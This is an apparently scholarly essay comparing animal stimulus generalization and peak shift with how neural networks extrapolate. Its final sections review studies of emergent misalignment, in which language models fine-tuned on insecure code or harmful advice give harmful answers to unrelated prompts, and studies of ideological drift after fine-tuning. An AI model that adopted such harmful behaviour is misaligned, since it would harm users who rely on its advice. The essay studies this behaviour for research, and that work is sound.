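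In the overlap model, the plover's own egg is S+ and the sand or gravel around the nest is S−. The egg differs from the background because it has some darker and some lighter patches, so an egg with still darker and still lighter patches lies further out in the same direction. But nobody trained the plover, and Ghirlanda and Enquist chose the background as S− after the preference was known. They call the interpretation provisional because the original study compared only one kind of dummy with real eggs. They also make a testable prediction that a plover should prefer a plain egg the color of the nest to a dark egg with light speckles.

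Zebra finches are a more convincing case, because young birds learn from their parents what each sex looks like. Males prefer a beak color shifted from their mother's in the direction away from their father's, as expected if the mother were S+ and the father S−.

In a 2003 review of research on peak shift and supernormal stimulation, Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between the two. They attribute both to interference between positive and negative stimuli. How much the strongest response exceeds the response to the familiar stimulus depends on how the stimuli vary. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, responding peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much higher there. When a change adds or removes stimulation, responding often rises all the way along the range, and some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than any familiar one.

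### Where the growth stops

Another experiment casts doubt on the claim that intensity gradients keep rising. Twelve pigeons learned to peck at one brightness (S+) of a single-wavelength light and not at another (S−). When tested, every bird responded most to a brightness beyond S+ on the side away from S−. Of the six birds tested with only three brightness levels beyond S+, four had gradients with a clear peak and two responded most to the most extreme level. The other six were tested over a wider range, and all had gradients with a peak. A gradient that seems to rise without limit may have a peak beyond the test range.

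Observations of other species are consistent with this. Livesey and McLaren discuss training with two similar grays. An animal that had learned to choose the brighter one could apply that rule to a nearly white stimulus. But many laboratory animals show little or no such preference for stimuli that look very different from S+.

Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge that gradients sometimes turn down. They argue that this happens because the formula includes only two experiences, while a real animal has had many others, learned and inherited. That may well be true, but the same argument could explain any gradient unless someone identifies the other experience and shows that removing it lets the rise continue. Another possibility is that cells deeper in the brain are tuned to particular levels of brightness, which would make responses rise to a peak and then fall, as they do for color. On either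 explanation, the straight-line formula describes responses near the training stimuli better than responses far from them. Twelve birds and one kind of light are too few to show how far the growth usually extends.

### Small networks trained on the same tasks

The overlap model describes an animal that has finished learning and assumes, sometimes wrongly, that how it learned makes no difference. Suppose one animal learns that a light predicts food and then gets food after the light and a tone together, while another only ever gets food after the pair. Both respond equally to the pair, but the first responds less to the tone. Psychologists call this blocking, and the overlap model explains only part of it. The responses of a network that learns trial by trial can depend on the order of its experiences.

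In earlier simulations, Ghirlanda and Enquist had found that simple networks with receptor activities as inputs generalized as the overlap model predicts. *How training and testing histories affect generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2007) then tested a simple network on findings that depend on the history of training and testing. The network reproduced the effect of errorless learning on peak shift, which Terrace had reported in pigeons, as well as the effect of testing without rewards and the tendency of responses to drift toward the middle of the test range. These results are some evidence for the network because it had been developed to explain other findings. They also weaken the case for a remembered average, which Thomas had used to explain why people's responses moved with the test range, because a network with ordinary associative memory can also produce such drift.

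Standard networks have more trouble reproducing how peak shift changes over the course of learning. *Temporal dynamics of generalization and representational distortion* found that students learning to tell complex sounds apart improved with training but also responded more to certain sounds they had never heard. Peak shift can therefore grow while accuracy improves, and it can also fade again. In *Predicting shifts in generalization gradients with perceptrons*, Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues (2012) tried to simulate such temporary shifts with perceptrons, simple networks that add up weighted inputs and pass the total through an output function. Standard perceptrons with one layer or several did not produce the shifts, but perceptrons did once the researchers replaced the output function with one resembling the tuning curve of a neuron in the cortex. The usual output function keeps rising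 or levels off as the total grows, whereas a tuning curve peaks at a preferred value and falls on either side of it.

The modified networks predict that individuals will show their largest shift after different numbers of trials, and that a shift will develop more slowly when the sounds are easy to tell apart. Whether the shift lasts should depend on which features of the sounds the learner uses and how the brain encodes them. *Individual differences during acquisition predict shifts in generalization (2014)* supports the idea that timing differs between people. Participants learned to identify simulated birdsongs and then had to pick out the target among songs of slightly different pitch. Those who had become moderately good at the task were more likely to show a shift than those who had done badly or very well. Comparing people at one moment is weaker evidence than following each person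 through training, but differences in timing might explain why heavily trained pigeons varied so much. If artificial networks behave the same way, a test at the end of training could miss a shift that was present halfway through.

### Large networks far from their training data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. They trained the networks on curved functions and examined the predictions along straight lines running outward from the origin. Just outside the training range, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in these predictions. The researchers also proved that predictions become linear along such lines for two-layer networks in an idealized setting, where the network is infinitely wide and learns in tiny steps. Training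 in that setting is equivalent to a kernel method with a kernel that does not fade with distance. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) extends the result to fully connected networks of any depth. It also shows that networks can extrapolate along higher-degree curves if they multiply their internal features together.

If a network has learned to output 0 at S− and 1 at S+ with a steady ramp between them, continuing that ramp in a straight line gives 2 at a point twice as far from S− as S+ is. The overlap model predicts this kind of growth. But if the training data also include many stimuli beyond S+, all with a target of 1, the ramp has leveled off by the edge of the data and the network continues at 1. Straight-line extrapolation therefore predicts overshoot only where the response was still rising at the edge of the training data.

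Xu and colleagues also identified two conditions under which a network extrapolates correctly. The target function must be linear, and the training data must cover all directions. They point out that a misleading correlation violates the second condition. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the data contain no camels on grass, and the network may extrapolate wrongly in that direction. The agent that ran to the right-hand end of the level when the coin was elsewhere had a similar gap in its training, since it had only seen the coin at that end. This connection is an inference, because Xu and colleagues do not discuss goals.

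What a network does beyond its training data also depends on the type of unit it uses. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² between −3 and 3 and then tested them further out. A ReLU network continues from the edge with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, rose past 9, the highest value in its training, and flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in language models, are nearly flat in one direction, but 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit on both sides because their units faced in both directions.

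These networks lack layer normalization, which most large models have. It rescales the activities in a layer to a standard average and spread, removing most of the information about how large they were. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its average output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. Without normalization, some training sets make the output grow without bound. In the paper's experiments with finite networks, those without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it quickly leveled off. The guarantee depends on how training finds a solution, because a network with normalization can also have weights that fit the data perfectly but produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

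Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that when networks take high-dimensional inputs such as images and text, their predictions instead move closer to one constant output as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is the best single answer a model could give without using the input. They trained models on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of objects the models had learned from photographs. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by how easily a separate small model could learn to tell it apart from the training data. The pattern appeared in two types of image network and in a language model, but not for adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network.

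Kang and colleagues argue that training concentrates a network's weights on the few directions that its training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs fall partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. What remains comes from the network's constants, which add up to roughly the best constant answer, meaning the best single answer to give regardless of input. This resembles a generalization gradient that fades with distance, except that the response need not fall to zero. If a network learns from S+ alone, with a target response of 1, the best constant is 1, and it should respond fully to everything. If half its examples are S− with a target of 0, the best constant under squared error is 0.5. Kang and colleagues do not make these calculations, but they follow from their definition. Unlike the network trained on S+ alone, a pigeon trained on one color pecks less at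 other colors, perhaps because it has already spent its life encountering things that are not food.

Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make a model more cautious. The model could classify an image, for a reward of 1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. It was trained to predict these rewards, which averaged −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, its predictions moved toward those averages, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, whose training labels don't include abstaining, almost never abstained.

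Rocha and colleagues argue that these findings do not conflict because they concern different networks. Output grows without limit when a network has no normalization, produces an unbounded number and receives low-dimensional inputs. Normalization limits the activations inside a network, and a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1. The experiments also departed from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made inputs larger along a fixed direction, much as an experimenter makes a tone louder. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of input, which is closer to changing the color of a light. The networks' outputs grew in the first setting and drifted to a constant in the second, which loosely matches the two shapes in the 2003 animal review. This match is an inference, and noise complicates it because adding noise to an image changes its overall strength as well as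 its pattern.

A language model's inputs are harder to place on a scale of intensity, because text comes from a fixed vocabulary and no word is twice as strong as another. The model's activations can still move along a direction that training has strengthened, but normalization often turns steady growth into a plateau. A plateau in a normalized network is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred a rule, unless the response also stops where the rule no longer applies.

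## The view that generalization is inference about a rule or category

In 1987 the American psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that a learner generalizes because it is working out which stimuli have the same consequence. A pigeon that gets grain at 550 nm knows that this light leads to food, but not how many neighboring lights do too. Shepard assumed that the learner takes S+ to belong to a region of stimuli that all lead to the same outcome, which he called the consequential region. Its response to a new stimulus then depends on how likely that stimulus is to lie in the region. A bird that pecks less at 530 nm may therefore see the difference from 550 nm but be less sure of food there.

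Shepard justified the assumption on evolutionary grounds. In a passage quoted in *Concept Formation*, he argued that an object that matters for survival always belongs to some natural class.

### From one example to a curve

The learner knows that the region contains S+ but not where it begins or ends. Suppose the region is an interval of length L, and every position that includes S+ is equally likely. A new stimulus at distance d from S+ then lies inside the region with probability 1 − d/L, or zero if d is greater than L. For example, a region 40 nm long that contains 550 nm has a 75% chance of also containing 540 nm.

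The learner doesn't know L either, so it has to average over the possible lengths. Suppose its belief about them follows the distribution (L/μ²) · exp(−L/μ), which gives little weight to very short or very long regions and has an average of 2μ. The chance that a stimulus at distance d shares the consequence of S+ is then

P(d) = ∫ (1 − d/L) · (L/μ²) · exp(−L/μ) dL, for L from d to infinity

= exp(−d/μ) · ∫ (u/μ²) · exp(−u/μ) du, for u from 0 to infinity = exp(−d/μ)

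The second line substitutes u + d for L. Its integral equals 1 because it covers the whole starting distribution. With μ = 20 nm, a light 10 nm from S+ has a probability of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

Other beliefs about length give somewhat different curves, but every curve is steepest right beside S+ and never gets steeper further out, so it has a pointed peak at S+ instead of a rounded one.

### More examples

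Shepard's calculation covers a single example. Extending it to several takes a further assumption, the size principle, which gives more weight to possible regions that contain fewer stimuli. It treats the examples as random draws from the region, so a region of length L yields any particular example with a probability proportional to 1/L, and n examples with a probability proportional to 1/Lⁿ. Each new example therefore shifts weight toward the shorter regions that contain all the examples so far.

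If the examples span 10 nm, a region 20 nm long has a quarter of the support of a 10 nm region after two examples, and 1/256 after eight. After four examples, a region 10 nm longer than their span has 6% of the support of the shortest region if they span 10 nm, and 32% if they span 30 nm. Many tightly grouped examples should therefore produce a narrow gradient, and a few scattered ones a wide gradient. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* found broad support for the principle in a diverse set of data.

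But the principle can't apply to every presentation of the same stimulus. If a pigeon treated each appearance of the 550 nm light as a new random draw, the calculated response at 540 nm would fall from 0.61 after one appearance to 0.33 after two and zero after three. Real pigeons see the light many more times than that and still peck at nearby wavelengths.

A region can also have gaps. Someone who hears that 16 belongs to an unknown set of numbers may think 64 is more likely to belong than 17, because "powers of two" is a plausible set. The same calculation then yields a jagged response that depends little on distance. The theory can describe both similarity and rules because the response is graded while many sets remain possible and becomes all or nothing when only one remains.

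### Exponential or bell-shaped

Shepard called the exponential curve a universal law, but some findings conflict with it. In a 2003 review, Ghirlanda and Enquist found that bell curves fit better for stimulus dimensions like color. Nosofsky (1988), in *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, describes the same disagreement in research on people. His analyses of how people confuse and classify similar stimuli had shown a Gaussian relation between similarity and psychological distance.

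Shepard replied that Nosofsky's stimuli were so alike that people often could not tell them apart. He defined generalization as a judgment that two clearly different things have the same consequence. Mistaking one for the other is a failure of perception, and random noise in perception and memory would naturally produce a bell curve. Ennis formalized this in 1988. In his model, the internal impressions a stimulus produces on different occasions scatter in a bell curve, while similarity between any two impressions still falls off exponentially. When stimuli are highly confusable, the scatter hides the exponential. Nosofsky found the proposal promising but noted that nobody had yet tested how accurately it fit the data.

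The two sides also measure distance differently. Animal researchers usually plot responses against wavelength or some other physical scale. Shepard and Kannappan explain that Shepard's distances come from multidimensional scaling, which places stimuli in a space according to how similarly learners treat them. A curve can be exponential on one scale but not on the other. The 11 lights in Guttman and Kalish's test were also about 12 nm apart on average, too far apart to show whether the top of the curve was pointed or round.

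The shape of the gradient matters for peak shift because subtracting one exponential curve from another of equal width by Spence's method leaves the peak exactly at S+. Shepard's theory also has difficulty producing peak shift, but for a different reason.

### What S− does to the region

Shepard and Kannappan point out that the curve should change as the learner learns which other stimuli have the consequence. With the distribution of lengths used above, the region's reach on one side of S+ is independent of its reach on the other. An unrewarded light at 560 nm therefore shows that the region stops before 560 nm, but not how far it extends toward 540 nm. The table gives the chance of reward for five lights, with μ = 20 nm. In the last column, the learner also misjudges each test light by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 nm.

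| Light | S+ only | S+ and S− | S+ and S−, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 nm | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 545 nm | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 550 nm (S+) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 555 nm | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 560 nm (S−) | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Without noise, S− makes the curve lopsided but doesn't move its peak, because the learner is certain that S+ is in the region and no other stimulus can be more likely to be in it. Hanson's pigeons pecked more at 540 nm than at S+, which was 550 nm, so this simple version of the theory doesn't explain peak shift.

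Noise moves the peak because a learner that misjudges S+ may take it for a light on the dangerous side, where the chance of reward drops quickly. Lights a little further from S− are safer. The calculated peak is at 546.8 nm, with a height of 0.75. After training on S+ alone, the same noise leaves a peak of 0.83 at S+, so the shifted peak is again too low to match Hanson's birds. The calculated response is also still lower at 540 nm than at 550 nm. More noise would help, but Hanson trained one group to tell 550 from 555 nm, which limits how much noise one can reasonably assume. (The calculation is an illustration made here, not a published model of Hanson's data.)

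Uncertainty can also come from the reward. If S+ is rewarded only some of the time, a learner may suspect that another light brings reward more reliably. Or the learner may have inferred a relational rule, such as "the bluer, the better", which implies that a light bluer than S+ should be more rewarding. That rule predicts that responding rises or levels off as the light gets bluer but never falls, so it can't produce Hanson's gradient by itself either. A group average can still show that gradient if only some of the group follow the rule.

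### People who report different rules

Lee, Hayes and Lovibond (2018), in *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization*, tested this possibility. In their first experiment, students predicted whether a vending machine would deliver a snack when it showed a colored circle. Eleven circles ran in equal steps from green to blue, or from blue to green for half the students. The sixth was S+ and the fourth was S−. The snack followed S+ 75% of the time, which left room for students to rate another circle higher. A second group saw only S+. Both groups then rated all 11 circles without feedback and answered questions about the rule they thought applied.

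Of the 46 students who learned to tell S+ from S−, 34 reported a relational rule such as "the greener, the more likely", and another 11 reported that one particular color brought the snack. Students with a relational rule gave high ratings all the way to the end of the range, while the others' ratings peaked near S+ and then fell. The average rating for the whole group was highest at the seventh circle, one step beyond S+, but neither the rise to that point nor the fall after it was statistically reliable.

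The second experiment replaced the snack with a mild electric shock, and students turned a dial to show how strongly they expected one. The two kinds of rule were more evenly split, with 14 students reporting a relational rule and 18 reporting similarity to S+. The group average now showed a reliable peak shift, again at the seventh circle.

For example, with made-up numbers, suppose half the participants follow a rule and rate S+ at 75, the next circle at 88 and the last at 92, while the other half go by similarity and rate them 80, 75 and 20. The group averages are 77.5, 81.5 and 56, which peak at the circle next to S+ although neither half's ratings do.

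The similarity group's average was also highest at the seventh circle in both experiments, which might suggest a small real shift. But a statistical test favored equal ratings for S+ and its neighbor, and only one person's ratings in each experiment clearly showed the shift. As the researchers had expected, training with S+ alone produced no shift, because it gives people no reason to prefer one direction. In the first experiment, though, most of the rule followers in that group favored greener circles, apparently because many associated green with "go".

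It is less certain how far the reported rules caused the ratings. Students described their rules after the test, so some may have been describing a pattern they had noticed in their own answers. In the shock experiment, only 25 of the 71 students gave a clear rule in their own words, and the rest were sorted by the rule they picked from a list. The experiment also measured sweating, which people can't easily adjust to fit a rule, but those readings were too variable to show anything.

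### A shift that disappears during the test

Averaging in this way does not explain every displaced peak in people, because Livesey and McLaren found one in people who had not found a rule. Their students learned to press one key for a shade of green and another for a very similar shade, with unrelated patterns in between to make the two hard to compare. The students were then tested without feedback on 15 hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue. In the first third of the test, accuracy was highest three steps beyond the trained shades and fell toward the ends of the range. By the last third, it stayed high all the way to the ends.

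In a second experiment, Livesey and McLaren asked students to describe the difference between the trained colors. Of the 74 who had learned the task, 42 could do so, and from the start of the test their accuracy was highest at the ends of the range. The other 32 began with a shifted peak and lost it as the test went on. Livesey and McLaren propose that people first respond by similarity, then notice from the wider range of test colors that the stimuli differ in hue, and adopt a rule. The students got no feedback during the test, so new rewards can't have caused the change.

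An earlier experiment with brightness by Jones and McLaren (1999) supports the same conclusion. Accuracy normally kept rising with distance from the trained levels. When they halved the training or made the feedback less reliable, most people could not state the rule, and their accuracy peaked close to the trained levels instead.

These results make it unlikely that peak shift in people always depends on a rule they can state. But they don't show that similarity is the only alternative to a rule. Some of the 32 students might have been following a half-noticed rule. The trained colors were also nearly identical, and with colors that close, noisy perception should shift the peak even for a learner that infers a region.

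People seem to shift both from rules to similarity and from similarity to rules. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in a review of how people and machines generalize, describe studies in which people started with a simple rule and gradually shifted to relying on similarity to remembered examples as the same examples came up again. Livesey and McLaren's students shifted from similarity to a rule. The difference may arise because repeated examples are easy to memorize, while a wide range of new ones makes the underlying dimension obvious.

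### Judging against the range

Adaptation-level theory, Thomas's explanation for peaks that move toward S−, can also explain ordinary peak shift without opposing tendencies or a stated rule. In Lee, Hayes and Lovibond's experiments, for example, the fourth and sixth circles used in training average five, so a student can learn that the right circle is one step above average. The 11 test circles average six, so one step above average is now the seventh circle, which is where both groups' average gradients peaked. A student trained on S+ alone starts with an average of six and should show no shift.

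Lee, Hayes and Lovibond considered this explanation and thought it unlikely to matter much, because five and six are close and most evidence for the theory comes from lopsided test ranges. But they found only a one-step shift, so the theory predicts their group peak about as well as the mixture of rules does. However, it doesn't explain why people with different rules gave such different ratings. It also does poorly with Livesey and McLaren's results. Their test colors were spread evenly around the trained pair, so the average should have barely moved, yet the peak still shifted.

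The theory wrongly predicts that animals' peaks shift more when S− is farther from S+. If S+ is 550 nm and S− is 590 nm, the training average is 570 nm, and S+ lies 20 nm below it. With a test range centered on 550 nm, the peak should then move to 530 nm, while an S− at 560 nm should move it only to 545 nm. Hanson's birds peaked at 540 nm in both cases, and Weinberg's rats shifted more when S− was closer.

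Labels also affect generalization. In *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, 24 students learned to recognize a tilted line, the eighth in a series of 11, with the tenth as S−. Their responses averaged position 6.6. Another 24 students did the same task but were told to imagine the line as a clock hand and think what time it showed. Their responses averaged 7.9, almost exactly at S+. The researchers conclude that naming the line turned a continuous range into categories and removed the shift. But naming may only have made the gradient narrower. As in the same paper's duration test, the range had more lines on one side of S+ than the other, so a wide gradient would pull the average off S+ even without a shifted peak.

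### Animals that have no words for the rule

Researchers who favor similarity can answer the human evidence by pointing out that pigeons and bees show peak shifts though they can't state a rule. Livesey and McLaren, following the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh, argue that most laboratory animals respond to physical similarity even when responding to a simple relation would serve them better. The rule account can't explain the animal results as an effect of averaging across individuals, because nearly all of Hanson's birds shifted individually, and Lee, Hayes and Lovibond acknowledge that gradients in animal studies are often remarkably uniform from one animal to the next.

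The pigeons are better evidence for this reply than Strang and Muth's bumblebees. The bumblebees' shift was weak, and a bee that had put S+ and its neighbor in one rewarded category would also visit both about equally often.

A comparison of rats and people also supports the reply. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment by Vermaercke and colleagues (2014) in which both species learned two kinds of category. One kind depended on a single feature, and the other required combining two features in a way that no simple rule describes. With enough training, rats and people learned both equally well. On new examples, the rats did about as well as before on both kinds, but the people did much worse on the kind without a simple rule, apparently because they had relied on rules even there.

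The reply counts against verbal rules, but Shepard's theory does not require words. He meant it to cover animals as well as people, and a pigeon could act on a region without being able to describe it. Spetch and Cheng's pigeons produced a step-shaped gradient, much as if they had sorted durations into two categories.

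## Whether trained behavior in networks fades with distance, and which distance

If trained behavior spreads by similarity, as Spence assumed, it should fade steadily as prompts get farther from the training examples. Testing this in a language model requires a way to measure that distance.

The distance between two colors of light can be measured in wavelength, but there is no obvious way to measure how far a request for Python code is from a complaint about a husband. Researchers have compared prompts by subject, wording and type of task, by the activations they produce in the model, and by how much training on one prompt would change the model's answer to another. These measures often disagree, so a behavior can fade with distance on one measure but not on another.

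### Harmful answers and distance in activations

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that this harm, which at first seemed to have no gradient, spreads unevenly, and that the original model's activations can be used to predict where it will be worst.

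They made 12 fine-tuned models from six open models, of 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four sets of bad examples: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For the test, they sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Because some requests leave little room for a harmful answer, they kept only the 822 that a smaller model had answered harmfully when told to be evil.

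To measure distance, Li and colleagues ran each model on its training prompts before fine-tuning. They recorded each prompt's activations in a middle layer as a list of numbers and averaged these lists into a central point. A test prompt's distance was 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between its activations and that point. GPT-5.4 scored each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil).

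In all 12 settings, answers were less harmful the further a prompt was from the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfectly consistent decline and 0 is no trend. For the original models it was −0.07, so the trend came from the fine-tuning.

These correlations make single prompts look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them in bins of up to 20 and correlated distance with the bins' average scores, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relation is a straight line with random scatter around it, a correlation of only −0.22 across individual prompts would produce the ordinary correlation of −0.72 they found across bins. Distance would then explain about 5% of the variation between prompts. It would be useful for comparing large groups of prompts,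 but not for deciding whether a particular prompt is safe.

The trend could also arise because some prompts are more open-ended than others. "Write me a poem" leaves more room for harm than "translate this sentence", so if open-ended prompts are also closer to the training data, distance would predict harm without causing it. GPT-5.4 rated how much freedom each prompt allowed, and the more open-ended prompts were closer to all three sets of advice, but open-endedness was not strongly linked to distance from the insecure code. The four models trained on insecure code are therefore better evidence for an effect of distance than the eight trained on advice.

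Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with two ways of making the original models behave badly without training them. They either used the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to tell a model to be evil or showed it eight evil answers. The table gives the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure code data, this time over all 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
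|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply give a model an evil persona, because only the fine-tuned models show a consistent decline. That pattern holds for Qwen3.5 and Gemma, but Olmo shows the same decline when told to be evil, without any training on the insecure code. In Olmo, prompts near the code data may elicit harmful answers for a reason other than fine-tuning.

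### Predicting from activations before fine-tuning

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested how well a model's activations before fine-tuning predict its answers afterward. In two Qwen models, they measured how strongly each test prompt's activations pointed along 150 random directions, then used those measurements in a regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation on held-out prompts.

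That is much more than 5%, but this regression doesn't measure distance from the training data. It was fit to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts, so it may have learned which kinds of prompt are easy to answer harmfully regardless of training. Differences between prompts can't be the whole explanation, though, because models fine-tuned on different data did badly on different questions.

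In a second analysis, more relevant to distance, Zhang and colleagues found the 128 directions along which the training prompts' activations varied most, and calculated how much of each test prompt's activation lay along them. Test prompts with more overlap had activation shifts more like those of the training prompts during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, the overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. The result is about activations, and a similar shift need not mean an equally harmful answer.

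### Political views

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) reports that trained behavior faded with distance in a setting without harmful data. Fine-tuning models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their views, and the shift was smaller for questions further in meaning from the training conversations. It still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

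Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose. The slanted answers moved the model's views in the expected direction on most other subjects. The shift was largest on ideological topics such as criminal justice, smaller on everyday ones such as vacation planning, and close to zero on questions like whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. This looks like a gradient, but the researchers chose the categories by hand, and questions like the one about jigsaw puzzles leave little room for a political slant to show.

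One comparison by Graham and colleagues is hard to explain by distance between subjects. They trained another model on 100 conversations about music in the voice of a conservative, working-class fan of country music. On prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, its answers scored 0.65 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28 and the original model 0.09, though country music is surely further from such prompts than economics is. They attribute their results to the model inferring an ideological identity from the data and applying it elsewhere. This explanation is closer to Shepard's inferred region than to a sum of similarities.

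Training can change a model's answers on a distant subject without the trained content spreading to it. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political views, but they usually gave similar answers, with no clear liberal or conservative lean.

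### Subject or task

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the subject of a prompt from its task by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all of them. Misalignment was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, and it varied much less with the subject. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both can tell the user directly what to do.

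Subject still matters somewhat. In a related experiment, researchers misaligned one model on medical tutoring and trained a second model on its outputs. The second model gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring prompts, 75% of medical advice prompts, 45% of financial tutoring prompts and 26% of requests to summarize text about sports. The rate was higher for medical advice than for the trained task, perhaps because advice leaves more room for harm. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room for harm prompts left, and prompts with higher ratings drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

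They avoided this problem by repeating the test in an invented language. They trained a small network from scratch on strings of symbols, where the subject determined which sequences could appear and the task determined which part of the sequence was the answer. Each task had two valid answers, labeled "aligned" and "misaligned". They trained the network to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then the misaligned one for a single combination of subject and task. The misaligned answer spread further to similar subjects and tasks, and task similarity mattered more. Since neither answer was harmful, the result can't come from some prompts leaving more room for harm.

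The spread was also wider for tasks the network had already learned well, perhaps because it handled those tasks in the same way for every subject. In Spence's terms, earlier training had widened the gradient for those tasks.

Li and colleagues' work suggests why subject matter is a poor measure of distance. They rewrote bad medical advice as code-completion tasks with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Training data in the advice format produced more misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5% between formats. The code-format data lay far from the advice data in the original model's activations. So two prompts about the same subject can be far apart inside the model if they ask for different kinds of response. Askin and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a behavior that fades with distance in activations, though they sorted prompts by category and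 did not test this.

### Wording

Small changes to a prompt's wording can change the answer a great deal. Li and colleagues added random fragments of text to the end of eight standard questions from research on emergent misalignment. The gap between the most and least harmful versions of a question averaged 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance in activations did not predict which versions would be more harmful, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12 for the added fragments and between −0.23 and +0.07 for paraphrases.

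Position along a direction in activation space predicted harm better than distance did. Li and colleagues used the 822 original prompts to find the direction along which a fine-tuned model's harm scores rose most. A version's position along it then correlated with harm at 0.33 to 0.75. Unlike distance alone, a direction can separate two prompts that are equally far from the training data on opposite sides. The result gives some support to the view that training teaches a direction.

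Models generalize trained facts much less than trained behavior. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave the name of a fictional celebrity followed by a description. They gave the model the description and compared its scores for four possible names. Guessing would get 25% right, but the model got almost none. Whatever the description, it always gave higher scores to names that had appeared as answers elsewhere in its training. The original model, without fine-tuning, got nearly all of them right when the researchers put the same training data in its prompt.

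The reversed question was very close in wording to the training sentence, but the fact didn't carry over to it. The habit of answering with certain names, however, spread to every question. Connected facts carried over better. In a larger set of invented facts about 110 linked categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, possibly because the model could reach the answer indirectly through other facts. Adding model-written reversals and inferences to the training data also improved the results.

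*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar difference. Models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their opinions on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones, and their behavior on downstream tasks did not change. Views that a model had learned to state in conversation carried over to its actions more easily. The pigeon experiments offer little guidance on how learned facts generalize, because they measured how often a bird made a response it already knew.

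### Longer training and wider spread

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and separately on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version gave significantly worse answers than the secure one. The comparison matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can also damage a model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment after training on the top-voted answers to chemistry questions, though less than after training on the worst-rated ones. Li and colleagues compared their models only with the original models, so their harm scores may include some of this general damage.

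Misalignment appeared in seven training runs across five of the 12 models. Only two models became misaligned in both of their runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies during training and looked for the last one that was still aligned. In five of the seven runs, that copy had learned at least 90% of the coding skill. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%.

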